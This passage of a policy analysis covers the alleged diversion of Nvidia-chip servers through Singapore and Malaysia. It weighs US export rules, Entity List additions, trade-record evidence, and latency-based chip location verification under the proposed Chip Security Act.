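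Chatham House's argument also has an internal difficulty, because if smuggling supplies a large share of China's computing power, the success of Chinese developers is poor evidence that they can manage without restricted chips. DeepSeek would be an especially bad example if the unconfirmed reports linking it to the Singapore servers were correct. Chatham House wants governments to add limits on large amounts of computing power and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and to coordinate these with allies. It does not propose scrapping the existing controls.

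In a commentary published on 8 May, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) at the National University of Singapore used the Super Micro indictment as an example to argue that Singapore must move from "assumed trust" to "verified trust". It identified a blind spot in warehouses, where smugglers can relabel goods between the entry and exit controls. It recommended tracking high-risk goods all the way through the country, using AI to flag suspicious shipments, and making detection more likely.

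This would require more of Singapore than its ministers have accepted, since they say the country has no duty to enforce other governments' unilateral controls. It might also have done little to solve the mystery in the fraud case, because better tracking in Singapore would have shown the servers leaving for Malaysia, which the police already knew.

### Evidence from trade records

In September 2026 two groups published research based on sources other than prosecutions. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about US$13.4 million, around half of one per cent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment. The count includes only shipments that researchers could find, so it is a poor guide to the total trade.

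Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than US$3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling could plausibly produce this pattern because selling these chips is legal in China, so a smuggler has more to hide when the goods leave Malaysia than when they arrive. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when two countries classify goods differently or record different origins or destinations for goods shipped through a third country. The gap makes large-scale diversion through Malaysia more likely, but it doesn't show which servers were involved or whether they included the Singapore ones.

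### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule in mid-November that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The rule exempts chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction.

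In the Singapore case, suppliers had to judge a customer's declaration largely on their own, and the licence requirement addresses this central weakness. Aperia's executives allegedly misled three suppliers, none of which could see what the customer had told the others, whereas BIS would see all the licence applications. The alleged resales of the 917 servers would also have needed licences if the servers contained controlled chips and changed hands in Singapore or Malaysia. The applications will give Washington a record of who imports chips, which is roughly what Malaysia's trade minister asked for on 1 December.

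But a licence application can contain the same lie as an end-user declaration, and BIS needs staff to check it. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to buy through an American company, though BIS can punish an American company more easily than one in Singapore or Malaysia.

The rule's other main part deals with chips that stay where they are. In May 2026 BIS had confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to obtain advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). But Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips from someone else's data centre. ByteDance and Alibaba were using large volumes of US chips this way in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. Epoch's smuggling estimates don't include this rented computing power.

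Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. It applies to all of an operator's linked data centres together, so splitting a customer's computing among them does not avoid the rule. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

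Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This could affect much of the Malaysian industry, because much of its capacity serves the Chinese market. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Companies can submit comments until 19 January. The limits are close to what Chatham House recommended, although it wanted allies to adopt such measures together.

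Like the older controls, this part of the rule depends on what the supplier knows. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and Chinese companies may now need front companies to rent servers, as they previously did to buy them. This makes the hidden ownership that the Lowy commentary described a bigger problem.

BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the US export control system. These threats are meant to help where licences cannot, because American officials have little power to stop a shipment leaving Malaysia. They give Singapore and Malaysia a reason to enforce controls that neither country adopted, but may also make them more reluctant to admit any evasion they find.

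### Megaspeed and the Entity List

On 16 November, the day BIS filed the rule for publication, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on Megaspeed, which Singapore was also investigating. It says that the Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the BIS inspection at Megaspeed that same month. The statement adds that US authorities had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

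The American inquiry therefore began before Singapore's, although Singapore says it first heard of American interest through that inspection. The statement does not mention Singapore's repeated requests for help with Super Micro's records. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting, based on unnamed officials, that raises questions about how Washington handled the inquiry. The officials say Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". US prosecutors had not publicly charged Megaspeed by early December.

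On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They include Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies as part of Alibaba. BIS will presume that it should refuse any application for a licence to sell to the listed companies. The notice cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The notice contains no finding that any of them diverted chips.

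The listing avoids the delays of a criminal case, because BIS can act on a risk without waiting for a conviction. It came 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, so its main effect may be on other suppliers and on resold equipment. None of the six companies Singapore has charged is among the seven listed. A blacklist also works only against names officials already know, and Grunewald and Fist point out that a smuggler can set up a new shell company within hours or days for a few thousand dollars.

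## Whether chip location checks would have caught the servers

An American supplier selling one of these servers could ask the buyer who would use it, but could not see where it went next. Singapore's police traced the servers to Malaysia but needed foreign records to trace them further. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites the Singapore charges in arguing for location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place where it should be. Such a check might have shown Singapore whether the servers left Malaysia, but it could not have exposed a false end user at the time of sale, which is the subject of the fraud charges.

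### How a delay check works

An early and detailed proposal is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the think tank published in 2024. It advises against relying on GPS, which is easy to fake and may not work inside a data centre. It recommends timing a message between the chip and a trusted server at a known location:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
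2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server stops the clock and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 3 milliseconds, the signal has 1.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip can be at most 300 km from the server. Any time the chip spends on the signature, and any detour on the network, makes this maximum larger than the true distance. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a chip at any distance up to the maximum.

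For a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur, straight-line distances give these minimum times:

| Location of the chip | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 290 km | 2.9 ms |
| Singapore | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,540 km | 25 ms |

The operator could set the limit at 15 milliseconds, or 1,500 km, which would exclude every city in the Chinese mainland and still leave plenty of room for slow connections in Malaysia. Telling Malaysia from Singapore is much harder. Johor Bahru lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, and the delays to the two cities differ by only 0.2 milliseconds, much less than internet delays ordinarily vary. Moving the trusted server to Johor Bahru would not help much, because Singapore would then be a fraction of a millisecond away. A chip moved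 to Bangkok or Ho Chi Minh City would also pass the 15-millisecond limit, though it would fail if it went on to China.

Real connections are slower than these minimums. IAPS tested the idea on measured delays to a server in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which put the sender within 933 km of the server. That is more than twice the real distance, but a circle of that radius around Osaka still does not reach China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which put the sender within 4,848 km, so a regulator could not rule out China and would have reason to investigate. If connections within Malaysia were as slow for their length as the one from Tokyo, a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Johor Bahru would take about 7 milliseconds, and the chip would pass easily.

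### The method applied to the Singapore case

Even if such checks had been running in November 2023, when the alleged fraud began, the suppliers would have received the same declarations, because a check can start only once a chip is installed and switched on. The 41 alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial could also have gone unnoticed if the servers stayed where they were, because the key identifies the chip regardless of who owns it.

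The check would have been more useful after delivery, because it is best suited to showing whether the servers left Malaysia. If they ran there and someone then moved them to China, their replies would have become much slower or stopped. A single chip that stops replying may be broken or in storage, but faults would hardly explain the chips in hundreds of servers stopping at once. The last normal reply would also have given police an approximate date for the move, so they could search Malaysian shipping records for the days that followed.

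The servers may never have run in Malaysia. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. If the servers never ran in Malaysia, they would never have passed a location check there, and the only warning would be that chips expected in Malaysia had not appeared. Someone would need to know to expect them, so IAPS suggests pairing the checks with a central registry that lists each chip's serial number, buyer and location. Malaysia has no complete record of this kind.

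A location check would also fail to detect a Chinese company that rented the chips in a Malaysian data centre. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would correctly find all of those chips in place. The November BIS rule addresses remote access separately.

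Chips sold in 2023 and 2024 could probably have supported the checks if they were Nvidia H100s. IAPS says the H100 has security hardware that could likely support them after an update to its firmware, the chip's built-in software. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the necessary key on the chip (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). Developers have since demonstrated the method on H100s. But Singapore has not named the chip model in these servers.

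Even if the chips could have supported location checks, nobody was running them at the time, and no rule required owners to take part. An update sent out now would work only if owners installed it, and anyone hiding diverted servers would have a strong reason not to. Nvidia would have little leverage over them, since it already refuses to service or support diverted systems, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. A late update could still help if honest owners installed it, because investigators could then concentrate on the chips that did not respond.

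### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's position

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, about ten weeks after the first Singapore charges. Eight House members followed on 15 May with a bill requiring location verification on AI chips before export (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Its sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had earlier used Nvidia's Singapore billing to argue for stricter licensing. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, also told the government to explore location verification.

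The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative record on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. US authorities had arrested Super Micro's co-founder the week before. The revised bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment, rather than the original 180 days, to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage under which "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also count, so the mechanism need not be a signal from the chip.

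Company attestations are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. If the department accepted an owner's attestation alone, it would be relying on the kind of statement that allegedly misled the suppliers in Singapore.

Supporters are now trying to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders would include it in a package of amendments. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. On 3 December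 Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not enacted the Chip Security Act by early December.

Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the December 2026 hearing Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated after his November departure, told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

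Nvidia already has some of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Szkutak's *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (2025) reports that the underlying software uses communication delays between servers, much as IAPS proposed. The tool is much less useful to a supplier whose customer wants to hide chips than to an owner who wants to track them. On 2 December 2026 Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign clients. That would be a much bigger step, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed it.

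Nvidia has not endorsed the bill, and its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposes it. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account fits Nvidia's public position. By May 2025 the company had said that a system for reporting limited location data was technically feasible. It has declined to elaborate on whether such a system would stop smuggling.

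### Trust, cost and false alarms

Nvidia's worry about losing its customers' trust is better founded. In summer 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned the company over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer a Chinese supplier such as Huawei to an American one that can monitor them.

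Supporters answer that a delay check involves neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The draft bill also does not require kill switches and excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Some companies see a commercial benefit, and *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which companies reject the claim that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. The bill's proponents say it would allow sales to Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would go on to China.

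Some supporters want to go further, which weakens these assurances. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A foreign customer could reasonably see today's location check as a first step towards American control over whether the chip works.

Critics concerned about privacy compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to build official access into encrypted communications. Tao Burga, of the Institute for Progress, told AI Frontiers that a delay check would not reveal the chip's exact location or anything about the customer's work. This seems right for the basic method, because the timing calculation needs no access to customer data. IAPS concedes that a determined and well-resourced adversary could still fake a chip's location, but thinks imperfect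 checks would deter many smugglers and make the rest spend more.

Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS first proposed several dozen trusted servers, which would cost less than US$1 million for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about US$25,000 each per year, or US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million in total each year. The higher figure is nearly a quarter of what BIS spent on export enforcement in 2024, so it matters who pays, but it is small compared with the value of the transactions in the Singapore case. Critics also say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, though a firmware update would avoid them.

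False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. The check could not rule out any location on Earth for a chip on a connection that slow. IAPS also considered replacing the speed of light in fibre with the speed in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. Its experiments suggested that chips in their declared locations might then fail in more than half of cases. A strict check is easier in Malaysia, because even at the higher speed a reply from Sanya would take at least 12.5 milliseconds. But data centres change their network connections, and some operators may keep their machines off the public internet, so a missing or slow reply would justify asking the owner for an explanation before making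 an accusation.

Somebody would also have to act on the alerts. IAPS leaves open whether chipmakers or an agency such as BIS should run the checks. The bill would require chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Once a check showed that a chip was in China, American officials could do little to recover it, and BIS's small enforcement staff would struggle to follow up every warning received before then. An early alert could still have helped in this case because the alleged frauds continued for about 15 months. If the first servers did go to China, suppliers who learned of it could have refused the later orders.

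### Inspections, trackers and sales records

Inspectors can find out things that a delay check cannot reveal, such as the names on a data centre's contracts and who is using its machines. But smugglers can deceive inspectors with dummy equipment, as alleged in the Super Micro case. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly argues that the bill's "periodic" audits should be random or at very short notice. A signed reply would also help inspectors detect dummy servers, which have no chip with the right key.

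US authorities have also secretly placed physical trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A tracker can follow a server in transit, when the chip is switched off and cannot respond to a location check. But officials must already suspect a shipment to place one, so trackers would not have helped with servers whose paperwork aroused no suspicion.

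Better sales records would be the simplest improvement. Suppliers could record each chip's serial number, buyer and declared location, and give investigators prompt access. Police could then compare what a customer had told different suppliers, and identify a missing chip if it later turned up in China. Records cannot show that a server has moved, but investigators need them to compare the result of a location check with the declared location. Super Micro could give Singapore's police the records they want without any new chip technology.
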